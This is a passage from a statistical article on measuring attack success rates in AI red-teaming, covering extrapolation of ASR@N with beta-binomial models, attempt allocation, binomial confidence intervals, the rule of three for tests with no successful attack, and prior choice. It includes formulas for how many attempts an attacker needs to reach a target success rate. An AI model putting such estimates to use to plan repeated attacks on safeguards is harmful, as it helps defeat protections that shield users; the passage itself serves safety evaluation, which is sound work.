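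The anchored estimate was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, so most of its errors dangerously understated the risk. The largest error was for attacks with altered text on GPT-4.1-mini, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate r. Solving the anchored formula for N gives n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − r)]^(1/α). In three tests with 200 attempts per request, the method predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

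When α is small, this calculation is extremely sensitive to its value, because the exponent contains 1/α. In the running example, the estimated number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 50% is about 42,000 with the moment-based fit and 3,400 with maximum likelihood. The data give little basis for choosing between the two fits, but a developer might find the first figure reassuring and the second alarming.

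### Converging on the wrong answer

If θ follows a beta distribution, the maximum likelihood fit is consistent, so it approaches the true distribution as the number of prompts grows. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 prompts with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and found that estimates from 50 attempts per prompt were almost as precise as estimates from 1,000. They also show that the variance of the fitted α and β falls in proportion to 1/K. The simulation assumes the beta model, so it measures how well the method works when that model is true.

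When the beta model is wrong, the fit converges to the beta distribution that best matches the data, which may give the wrong ASR@N. Kazdan and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed set of problems as the number of attempts at each grows, and state that the limiting prediction need not equal the true pass@k.

Populations A and B show how large the error can be. With two attempts per prompt, a beta distribution with α = 0.8 and β = 7.2 reproduces the counts from both populations exactly. As the number of prompts grows, the estimate of ASR@100 therefore converges to 88.6% for both, which is 38.6 points too high for A and 10.9 points too low for B. The usual standard error would shrink towards zero, so the estimate would look increasingly reliable even though these errors would remain.

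Maximum likelihood is not unbiased in general, although Kazdan and colleagues also list unbiasedness among its advantages. In a test with a single prompt, for example, the best-fitting beta distribution narrows to a point at the measured rate. The method then reproduces the plug-in estimate, which is too low on average for more than one attempt, even if θ follows a beta distribution. With more prompts the bias can be much smaller, but it is not guaranteed to be zero.

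The beta model also assumes that no prompt has a success probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually succeed and that ASR@N will approach 100%. This may be false if, for example, a filter always blocks certain requests. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of prompts can never succeed and the success probabilities of the rest follow a beta distribution, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π.

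Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, found that a separate allowance for zeros was particularly informative when many tasks had success probabilities near zero. Red-team data are usually like this. But a small test provides little information about π, because a prompt with θ = 0.1% fails all ten attempts 99% of the time, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that can never succeed.

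How much the ceiling matters depends on α. When α is as low as in the running data, the beta model approaches 100% so slowly that the limit has little practical importance. Even after a million attempts, the anchored estimate would be 59% with the moment-based fit and 70% with maximum likelihood. The prompts that matter for ASR@1000 are those with θ around 0.1%, and the ten attempts don't reveal how many of them there are.

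Singh and Singh tested the beta model on data it had not been chosen to suit. They fitted it to the counts expected from 64 attempts per problem and compared its predictions with rates based on all 10,000 attempts. To allow for problems with no recorded success, they added half a success and half a failure to each problem's results.

| Problems and model | Pass@1000 from 10,000 attempts | Beta-binomial prediction |
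|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 31.9% | 27.7% |

For GSM8K, the model understated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of more than 85. That would matter to someone counting the prompts that remain unsolved, but the error in the success rate is only 0.2 points. The largest error in percentage points is for CodeContests, where the predicted success rate was 4.2 points too low. An error of that size might be acceptable in a rough risk estimate, but the prediction was based on 64 attempts per problem and counts with no sampling error.

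Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates up to n, the range of values that the counts allow beyond n, and, separately, each model's forecast as a result that depends on that model's assumptions. For the running test, a developer could report an ASR@10 of 15.0% as a measurement and 34% to 55% as forecasts for ASR@1000. The true value could lie outside that range, as the populations with 28% and 74% show.

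### Giving hard prompts more attempts

At large N, nearly all the uncertainty comes from prompts with low success probabilities. Whether a prompt has θ = 25% or 75% makes no practical difference to ASR@1000, since an attacker would almost certainly succeed on either. Kazdan and colleagues therefore propose moving attempts from easy prompts to hard ones.

They derive the ideal allocation for the per-prompt plug-in estimate. For a prompt with success rate θ and b attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts all fail has a variance of approximately k²θ(1 − θ)^(2k−1)/b. For a fixed total number of attempts, the total variance is lowest when each prompt's share is proportional to the square root of θ(1 − θ)^(2k−1). This share peaks at θ = 1/(2k), which is 0.05% for k = 1000. A prompt with that success rate should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with θ = 1%.

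The tester doesn't know θ, so Kazdan and colleagues use a simple rule instead. Each attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, and ties are broken by the fewest attempts. Because the rule uses only past results, the beta-binomial likelihood remains valid even though the number of attempts depends on the outcomes.

In simulations, the allocation rule helped most when one problem had a success probability of 0.01% and all the others were between 10% and 30%. Its benefit on real data is unclear. Kazdan and colleagues used at most about 100 attempts per problem to predict success rates for up to 1,000 attempts on programming problems, mathematics problems and AdvBench prompts. The beta-binomial fit gave the most accurate predictions overall, but they combined it with the new allocation and compared the result with older methods that used equal allocation. They acknowledge that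 the effect of the allocation alone was difficult to isolate.

For a typical red-team test, the gain would be small. The rule never returns to a prompt that has had a success while any other prompt still has none, so it amounts to taking the prompts in turn and dropping each at its first success. In the running test, this saves 8% of attempts, enough to give each of the 170 prompts that never succeeded about one more. If some prompts can never succeed, the rule keeps testing them indefinitely and yields no more data on the easy ones. The convergence proof excludes this case by assuming that every success probability is above zero.

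The number of attempts per request can also vary without any plan, for example when the data come from ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues simulated this by drawing each request's number of attempts at random between 1 and twice the intended average. Errors were larger than when every request had the same number of attempts. With an average of 50 attempts and a target of 200, the form of SABER that uses both fitted parameters had a mean error 0.8 points lower than that of the anchored form, which needs a reliable measurement at a single value of n.

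Testers who reallocate attempts among prompts still need a model to extrapolate, unless some prompts receive as many attempts as the attacker would make. Singh and Singh note that testing hard tasks more often does not by itself determine pass@k at large k. A tester can choose a random sample of the resistant prompts and test each one as many times as the attacker would.

Suppose the tester in the running example picks 20 of the 170 prompts without a success and makes up to 990 more attempts at each, stopping at the first success. If five of the 20 succeed, the estimate of ASR@1000 is 15% + 85% × 25%, or about 36%. This estimate is unbiased for any distribution of θ, because it adds the share of prompts that succeed within ten attempts to an unbiased estimate of the share that succeed later. Its standard error is about eight percentage points. It requires up to 19,800 extra attempts, about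 ten times as many as in the original test.

The same budget would allow about 100 attempts at each of the 200 prompts. This would give a more precise estimate of ASR@100 and reduce the extrapolation from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, but the estimate of ASR@1000 would still depend on a model. The random sample gives a noisier estimate, but the tester can calculate its error. The tester can also use the sample to check a model's forecast. For example, if the forecast for ASR@1000 is 74%, about 14 of the 20 resistant prompts should succeed.

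## Putting bounds on the figure, and what a change of scale does

Most of the estimates so far have come with a standard error, which applies only to the scale it was calculated on. A developer who has measured μ often wants a range for another quantity, such as the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 uses. Some estimates and ranges can go straight into the formula for the new quantity, while others have to be recalculated.

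### One result on two scales

Suppose a function g turns a rate p into a risk. If the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is p̂, the maximum likelihood estimate of the risk is g(p̂). When each risk corresponds to one rate, g only relabels the rates, as with the odds earlier. When several rates give the same value of g, as 30% and 70% both give p(1 − p) = 0.21, we assign that value the highest of their likelihoods. The value g(p̂) still has the highest likelihood, so the rule holds for any g.

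Applying a function g to an unbiased estimate keeps it unbiased only if g is linear. For example, the share of successes X/n is unbiased for p. By Kolmogorov's theorem, g(X/n) can be unbiased for g(p) only if g is a polynomial of degree at most n. If the highest power in g(p) is p^m, with m at least 2, the average of (X/n)^m contains p^m multiplied by n(n − 1)…(n − m + 1)/n^m, which is less than 1. The lower powers of X/n contribute nothing to the p^m term, so the average of g(X/n) cannot equal g(p).

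This is why the earlier unbiased estimates of 3.3% for μ and about 83% for the risk over 50 fresh prompts don't match. A μ of 3.3% implies a risk of 81.3%.

### Carrying an interval through a formula

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure meant to produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The percentage that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage. For the running data, 3.3% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, adjusted for clustering, gives an interval of 1.7% to 4.9% for μ.

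Fresh-prompt risk over 50 uses, 1 − (1 − μ)^50, rises with μ, so an interval for μ from 1.7% to 4.9% gives an interval for the risk from 57.9% to 91.8%. In every repetition of the test, the risk interval contains the true risk exactly when the μ interval contains the true μ, so the two have the same coverage. If a quantity falls as μ rises, the upper end of the μ interval gives the lower end of the new interval, and vice versa. For example, the number of fresh prompts that gives an even chance of at least one success is about 21 at the estimated μ, with an interval from 14 to 40.

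A standard error can't go through the formula in this way. Substituting 0.81 percentage points for μ gives 33%, which isn't the standard error of the risk. The usual solution is the delta method, which replaces the curve with its tangent at the estimate. The slope there is 50 × 0.967^49, or 9.66, so the standard error of the risk is about 9.66 × 0.81, or 7.8 percentage points. The resulting interval is 66.0% to 96.6%.

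Both ends of the delta-method interval are higher than those of the carried interval, by 8.1 and 4.8 points. The delta method in effect converts the limits of 1.7% and 4.9% using the tangent instead of the curve, and the tangent lies above the curve because the curve bends downward. The curve's slope is 21.4 at the lower end and 4.3 at the upper end, so a fall in μ reduces the risk by more than the tangent predicts, and a rise increases it by less. The carried interval therefore reaches 23.4 points below the estimate but only 10.5 above it. For 100 uses, the delta method gives an impossible upper limit of 102.2%, while the carried interval runs from 82.3% to 99.3%.

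The delta method does much better on a scale where the relationship is nearly linear. The logarithm of the chance of no success in 50 uses is 50 ln(1 − μ), which is nearly linear in μ at low rates. Applying the method on this log scale and converting back gives an interval of 57.6% to 91.8%. The delta method is therefore not invariant, because its interval depends on the scale used.

Converting an interval to another scale does not change its coverage, so if the first interval has poor coverage, the converted one will too. The range of 1.7% to 4.9% relies on a normal approximation, but the data are very skewed. An interval built on the log-odds, ln(μ/(1 − μ)), and converted back runs from 2.0% to 5.3%, which gives 64.1% to 93.5% for the 50-use risk. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods for small AI evaluations, found that an interval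 of this type consistently held its stated coverage on numeric scores. That is a reason to prefer it here, although a test in which 85% of prompts score zero may be a harder case than most.

The method also works only if the risk depends on a single uncertain quantity. Feng and colleagues build a normal interval for α and put its endpoints into their anchored formula for ASR@N, which treats the measured ASR@n as exact. In the running data, even if α were known to be 0.091, the uncertainty in ASR@10 would make the forecast for ASR@1000 range from 41% to 47%, so a complete interval has to let both quantities vary.

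### Intervals from a handful of successes

Suppose a tester tries 100 independently drawn prompts once each, and three attacks succeed. The table compares five 95% intervals for μ. Its last column gives each method's exact coverage in tests of this size when the true rate is 3.3%.

| Method | Interval for μ | Carried to 50 fresh prompts | Coverage at μ = 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.34% to 6.34% | −18.7% to 96.2% | 84.0% |
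| Wilson | 1.03% to 8.45% | 40.3% to 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.62% to 8.52% | 26.8% to 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.09% to 8.43% | 42.2% to 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.85% to 7.79% | 34.8% to 98.3% | 94.7% |

The normal (Wald) interval uses the measured rate to calculate its standard error, so a tester who happens to see few successes gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval. At a true rate of 3.3%, 15.4% of tests produce no success or just one, and the interval then ends below the true rate. That should happen in only 2.5% of tests, and it is dangerous because it understates the risk.

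The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated from the candidate. Its ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. Its centre is (X + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), or 4.7% here, as if the tester had seen about two more successes and two more failures. The Agresti–Coull interval puts this adjusted rate and sample size into the normal formula, which gives 0.65% to 8.83%.

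Clopper–Pearson excludes a rate only if the observed count, or a more extreme one in the same direction, would be less than 2.5% likely at that rate. For three observed successes, the interval runs from 0.62%, where three or more successes have a 2.5% probability, to 8.52%, where three or fewer do. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% but makes the intervals wider.

The Bayesian methods combine the test results with a prior distribution for μ. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after X successes in n trials the posterior (the updated distribution) is a beta distribution with parameters X + a and n − X + b. The interval covers the middle 95% of the posterior. A flat prior has a = b = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½. Thulin (2013) points out in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the Clopper–Pearson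 limits are also beta quantiles, which explains why the results look so similar.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that a larger sample does not always improve the normal interval's coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from the outcome of exactly one success, which has a probability of about 15%. The upper limit for that outcome is 0.5006% with 591 trials but 0.4997% with 592, so the interval no longer includes the true rate. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and Agresti–Coull for more, and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless guaranteed coverage is required.

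Later comparisons mostly agree. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, checked every sample size up to 1,000 and found that adding four imaginary observations works best at the 95% level. But the rates tested start at 1%, and red-team rates are often lower. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 89%, with 11 trials and a rate of 95%. Coverage is the same at a rate of 5%.

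Closer to zero, the Wilson interval's coverage can be worse. Brown and colleagues find a limiting coverage of 83.8% when the rate is 0.1765/n. Just below that rate, at least one success occurs 16.2% of the time, and even a single success puts the interval's lower end above the true rate, so the interval overstates the risk. Its upper end remains reliable at low rates, where the true rate exceeds it at most about 2.5% of the time.

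A safety claim often needs only an upper limit, so the error at that end of the interval matters on its own. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the Wilson interval's coverage looks better when researchers count both tails together, which can hide an imbalance between them. In this example, the Jeffreys interval's upper limit of 7.79% is slightly too low. If the true rate were 7.79%, three or fewer successes would occur 4.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. A regulator who wants a guaranteed ceiling therefore has a good reason to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

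### Simulations with 3 to 100 data points

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated AI evaluations. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), giving 80,000 data sets in all. They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true rate.

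With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same design gives the coverage with fewer questions.

| Questions | Coverage of the 95% normal interval | Tests with all successes or none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 18% |
| 30 | 87% | 6% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 2% |

The last column accounts for most of the shortfall. When every result is the same, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also had poor coverage. Its interval shrinks to a point when every attack fails, because resampling a set of failures produces only failures. Wilson and the flat-prior Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper–Pearson exceeded it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives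 similar results for 20 observations, with mean coverage of 85.1% for the normal interval and 95.3% for Wilson.

However, the design favours the Bayesian interval because the simulated rates came from the same flat distribution that the interval assumes, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatched priors made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly with more data. None of these rates is as extreme as 3.3%, though the exact coverages in the earlier table favour the same methods.

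They also simulated questions in groups, with success rates that followed a beta distribution across groups. Red-team data have the same beta-binomial structure. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, and the normal interval's coverage was too low even with clustered standard errors. However, the simulated data again came from the Bayesian model's own priors.

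The running test has 200 groups, so the normal approximation is more reliable than it would be with only a few. As a check, the Wilson formula with the effective sample size of about 490 gives 2.0% to 5.3% for μ, the same as the log-odds interval. For ASR@10, each prompt supplies a single yes or no, so no adjustment is needed. With 30 successes in 200 prompts, Wilson gives 10.7% to 20.6%. For an attacker who makes ten attempts on each of five new prompts, the estimated chance of at least one success is 55.6%, with an interval of 43.3% to 68.5%.

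### Posterior quantiles and posterior means

A posterior assigns a probability to every range of μ. If the risk formula always increases with μ, it converts each range of μ into a range of risk with the same probability, so applying it to a posterior quantile of μ gives exactly the same quantile of the risk. With three successes in 100 and a flat prior, the median of μ is 3.62%, and the formula converts this to a median 50-use risk of 84.2%.

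Applying the formula to the posterior mean of μ does not give the posterior mean of the risk. The mean of μ is 3.92%, which the formula converts to a risk of 86.5%, but the mean of the risk is 80.4%. This is Jensen's inequality again, with the spread now coming from uncertainty about μ. *A new Bayesian discrepancy measure* (2021) adds that the posterior mean does not exist for some models.

The difference arises because the mean minimises expected squared error while the median minimises expected absolute error, as *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) notes. Squared error in μ is a different penalty from squared error in the risk, so converting the best estimate of μ to the risk scale doesn't give the best estimate of the risk. The median minimises expected absolute error on either scale, but it has no simple equivalent for several parameters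 at once.

Statisticians can also restore invariance by changing how they measure error. *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions* (2025) describes intrinsic losses, which compare the probability distributions that two parameter values imply rather than the values themselves. *Estimating the selection efficiency* (2009) applies this idea to a binomial proportion and obtains an estimate and an interval that are both invariant under a change of scale.

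A separate problem is that a flat prior is flat on only one scale. On the log-odds scale, a flat prior on μ puts 46% of its probability between −1 and 1, but only 4% in the equally wide range from −5 to −3, which corresponds to success rates between 0.7% and 4.7%. It also implies a 91% chance, before any testing, that the risk over 50 fresh prompts exceeds 99%, which few developers who call the prior "uninformative" would accept.

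For the same three successes, switching to a prior that is flat on the 50-use risk lowers the posterior mean of μ from 3.92% to 2.65% and the mean risk from 80.4% to 68.7%. A prior that is flat on the log-odds gives a posterior mean of exactly 3% for μ, but it leaves no usable posterior if every attack fails or every attack succeeds.

### What the Jeffreys prior fixes

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that produces the same prior on every scale. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can distinguish neighbouring values of a parameter. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) explain the derivation in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*.

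For n trials with success rate p, the information is n/(p(1 − p)), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. On a new scale φ, the information is multiplied by (dp/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dp/dφ|, the same factor by which a probability density changes. Two analysts who apply the rule separately, one to the rate and the other to the log-odds, will therefore reach the same posterior. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) notes that in one-parameter problems this prior is also a matching prior, meaning that its intervals have close to their stated coverage.

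Jeffreys's rule makes the prior invariant, but not every summary of the posterior, so the posterior mean still changes with the scale. The prior also depends on the design of the test. Suppose the tester had planned to stop at the third success and reached it on attempt 100. The likelihood would be the same as with 100 planned attempts, but the Jeffreys prior would change, and the interval would be 0.63% to 7.07% instead of 0.85% to 7.79%. Lindley (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, considers this an error because ignorance about a chance shouldn't depend on how someone intends to study it.

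The Jeffreys rule causes a more serious problem for red-team data when there are many parameters. Robert and colleagues give an example with many groups of measurements, each with its own mean, in which the rule biases the estimate of their shared variance. A similar bias appears if a tester applies the rule separately to the success probability of each of the 200 prompts in the running test. The rule adds half a success and half a failure to each prompt, which raises the estimated average from 3.3% to 7.5%. The 95% posterior interval for that average is about 6.6% to 8.5%, which excludes the measured rate. Adding more prompts would not remove this bias, but fitting the beta-binomial model to all the prompts together avoids it.

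### Choosing a summary when the decision depends on expected harm

When harm is proportional to the number of successes, the posterior mean of μ is the right summary for a single decision. With three successes in 100 attempts and a flat prior, a developer should expect 3,922 successes in 100,000 hostile attempts. The posterior median would give 3,623 and the maximum likelihood estimate 3,000. The Jeffreys prior lowers the expected number to 3,465, so the choice of prior matters about as much here as the choice of summary.

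If the first success does all the damage, for example by revealing a dangerous recipe, expected harm is proportional to the posterior mean of the risk. The developer has to calculate this by averaging the risk over the posterior, which gives 80.4% for 50 fresh prompts. Putting the mean of μ into the formula instead gives 86.5%. If the benefit of release equals 83% of the harm, releasing the model is the better choice at the correct figure of 80.4%, but holding it back would seem better at 86.5%. The mean's lack of invariance is not a defect here, because expected successes and expected damage are different quantities.

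Unbiased estimates suit an organisation that adds up results from many tests, such as a regulator totalling the expected successes across 500 systems or a tester averaging over prompts. They don't offer this benefit to a developer making one release decision. Maximum likelihood estimates are useful for publication because readers can convert them to any scale and add their own priors, but they ignore uncertainty when harm is a curved function of the rate.

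The median works for a report whose readers use different scales, but it can understate expected harm when the posterior has a long upper tail, as it does here for μ. An upper limit suits a rule such as "release only if the risk is below 10%". It is also the best single estimate when understating the rate is much worse than overstating it. For example, the 97.5% quantile minimises expected loss if each point of understatement is weighted 39 times as heavily as a point of overstatement. Multiplying that limit by the harm does not give expected harm, because it treats a pessimistic value of μ as certain.

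## What can be said when no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random, tries each one once, and every attack fails. The measured success rate is 0%, so the plug-in estimates of the expected number of successes in M uses, M × 0, and the risk over M fresh prompts, 1 − (1 − 0)^M, are both zero. The estimates of ASR@N, the highest success probability and the share of prompts above any threshold are also zero, and the estimated number of attempts needed to reach a target rate is infinite. The normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%.

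But a model with a true rate of 0.2% would pass this test 55% of the time, and if given 1,000 new prompts, it would answer at least one of them harmfully 86% of the time.

Developers often publish results that show no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a share of 0.0%. The paper also shows that a test can miss failures that do occur. It examines 49 cases in which very large samples had shown that a model occasionally writes insecure code. With 1,024 outputs per case, 30 of the 49 showed no failure. In another example, a model was trained to avoid one security mistake. Samples of 2,000 outputs from before the training and 2,000 from after it would typically contain no mistakes,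 so a tester could not tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand outputs to show that it had.

### The rule of three

A test in which no attack succeeds still gives an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%.

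1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At any higher rate, at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, which raises the limit to about 1.5%.

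Solving the equation in step 1 exactly gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. For 300 attempts it equals 0.994%. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same form for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. The approximation is less accurate in very small samples. For a single prompt that resisted ten attempts, it gives an upper limit of 30% on θ, compared with an exact 25.9%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), writing for surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications, recommend the approximation for more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

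If every attack fails, more attempts lower the upper limit, but the lower limit stays at zero, a bound that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan a trial. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. A red-teamer who wants to show with 95% confidence that μ is below 0.1% needs 2,995 attempts with no successes. But a model that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, only 22% of such tests would end without a successful attack.

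The same arithmetic applies to each category of harm. If the 300 prompts covered ten categories equally, the limit for each would be 9.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators already require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and that the rule can make some of these side effects look more frequent than they are. A limit of 3/n reflects the size of the test as much as the danger, so a small test gives an alarmingly high limit even when the system is harmless.

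The n in the formula counts only attempts on the current model. Red-teamers often find a weakness, wait for a patch and test again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. If a model is retrained after 300 attempts with no successful attack, and 50 more attempts then fail, the results may justify an upper limit no lower than about 6%, based on the last 50 alone.

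When no attack succeeds, we can't estimate how strongly the results of repeated attempts on the same prompt are correlated. In Anthropic's browsing test of Claude Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts on 110 scenarios succeeded. If we treat the attempts as independent trials, the upper limit on μ is 0.27%. If we count scenarios instead, ASR@10 is below 2.7%, and so is μ, because μ cannot be higher than ASR@10. This limit holds however strong the correlation is, provided the scenarios are a random sample. A beta-binomial model with the correlation of 0.34 from the running data puts the limit on μ at 0.68%, but that correlation comes from a different test.

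### From the rate to the risk over many uses

Fresh-prompt risk rises with μ, so the upper limit carries straight through the formula. The exact limit on the rate satisfies 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and raising both sides to the power M gives an upper limit on the risk of

1 − 0.05^(M/n).

The upper limit on risk depends only on the ratio of uses to clean attempts. When the two are equal, the limit is 95%, so a clean test of 300 attempts is consistent with a risk of up to 95% over the next 300 uses. To lower the limit to 5%, a tester needs about 58.4 clean attempts per use, or 58,400 for 1,000 uses.

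Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They attribute the difficulty to how little information a record of failures contains, which a better statistical model cannot change.

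A developer who wants a best guess rather than an upper limit may prefer to average the risk over a posterior distribution. With a flat prior, the posterior after n clean attempts is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and n + 1, and the mean risk over M uses is M/(n + M + 1). The Jeffreys prior gives a mean risk of approximately 1 − √(n/(n + M)). After 300 clean attempts, the four methods give the following results.

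| Uses | Plug-in | Jeffreys prior, mean | Flat prior, mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0% | 29.3% | 49.9% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 51.9% | 76.9% | 99.995% |

For ten uses, all four methods estimate the risk at below 10%, which may be enough for a decision. For 1,000 uses, their estimates range from no risk to near certainty, because a test with no successful attacks can rule out high success rates but can barely distinguish between low ones.

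| True rate | Chance that 300 attempts all fail | Risk over 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.3% | 40.6% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 99.996% |

The risk over 1,000 uses rises from 1% in the first row to 63% in the third, but the chance of a clean test changes by a factor of only 1.3. A clean test therefore does little to change the relative weights the analyst gave beforehand to the attack success rates in those rows.

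Releasing the model in stages doesn't change the chance of a successful attack over the same number of uses. With a flat prior, the chance of no success in the first 100 uses is 301/401, and if there is none, the chance of no success in the next 100 is 401/501. The product over ten such stages is 301/1,301, or 23%, the same as for 1,000 uses released all at once. Staging helps because the developer can stop after the first success, provided someone notices it.

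### How far the prior decides the answer

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. It has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. They tried symmetric beta priors, from the flat one to ones with almost all their weight near 0 and 1, and the 95% upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. They conclude that priors which give such different answers are not uninformative here. Each of these priors also puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent, or of a model trained to refuse. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the flat prior among the default choices.

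Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. They choose one with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After updating on the 167 patients, the expected rate is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. But the beta distribution that fits the prior's mean and 95% limit also implies a 50% chance that the rate is below about one in 700 million, which nobody claimed and which can't be tested with data from 167 patients.

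The same thing can happen with red-team data. Suppose earlier models had an average rate of 0.5%, and the developer uses this as the prior mean. A beta prior with parameters 1 and 199 gives a mean risk over 1,000 uses of 67% after the 300 clean attempts. Parameters of 0.1 and 19.9 give the same prior mean but put more weight near zero, and the mean risk falls to 13%.

A developer who thinks the safeguard might be perfect could give a 50% prior probability to an attack success rate of exactly zero and spread the other 50% evenly over all other rates. The 300 failed attacks would raise the probability of a zero rate to 99.7%, and the risk of at least one successful attack in 1,000 uses would be 0.25%. This prior might be reasonable for a filter that always blocks certain words, if someone has checked its code. It is hard to defend for a language model that samples its words at random and gives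 almost any answer a nonzero probability.

Using the upper limit instead of a posterior can also backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that limit as the rate gives the child less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a plug-in rate of zero makes the disorder certain. With a prior based on expert advice, the chance was 5.3%. The "cautious" limit made the disorder look less likely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be false. A developer would make the same mistake by using an upper limit on a monitoring system's false-alarm rate when deciding whether an alert is a real attack.

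### What a clean result is worth as evidence

Kaur avoids a full prior by comparing just two rates, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is below 1. The main examples use r = 0.5, a halving of the rate. A clean test of n independent attempts has probability (1 − p)^n at the elevated rate and (1 − rp)^n at the acceptable one. Their ratio,

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n,

is the likelihood ratio. The odds that the rate is the elevated one are multiplied by this number, so a value near zero is strong evidence of safety and a value of 1 is no evidence. Kaur calls the largest factor by which any one result can move the odds, within a fixed budget, the evidential ceiling. In the direction of safety, a clean result reaches that ceiling, and no later relabelling of the results can raise it.

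The table compares no successes with exactly one success on AdvBench's 520 prompts, using r = 0.5. Values below 1 favour the acceptable rate.

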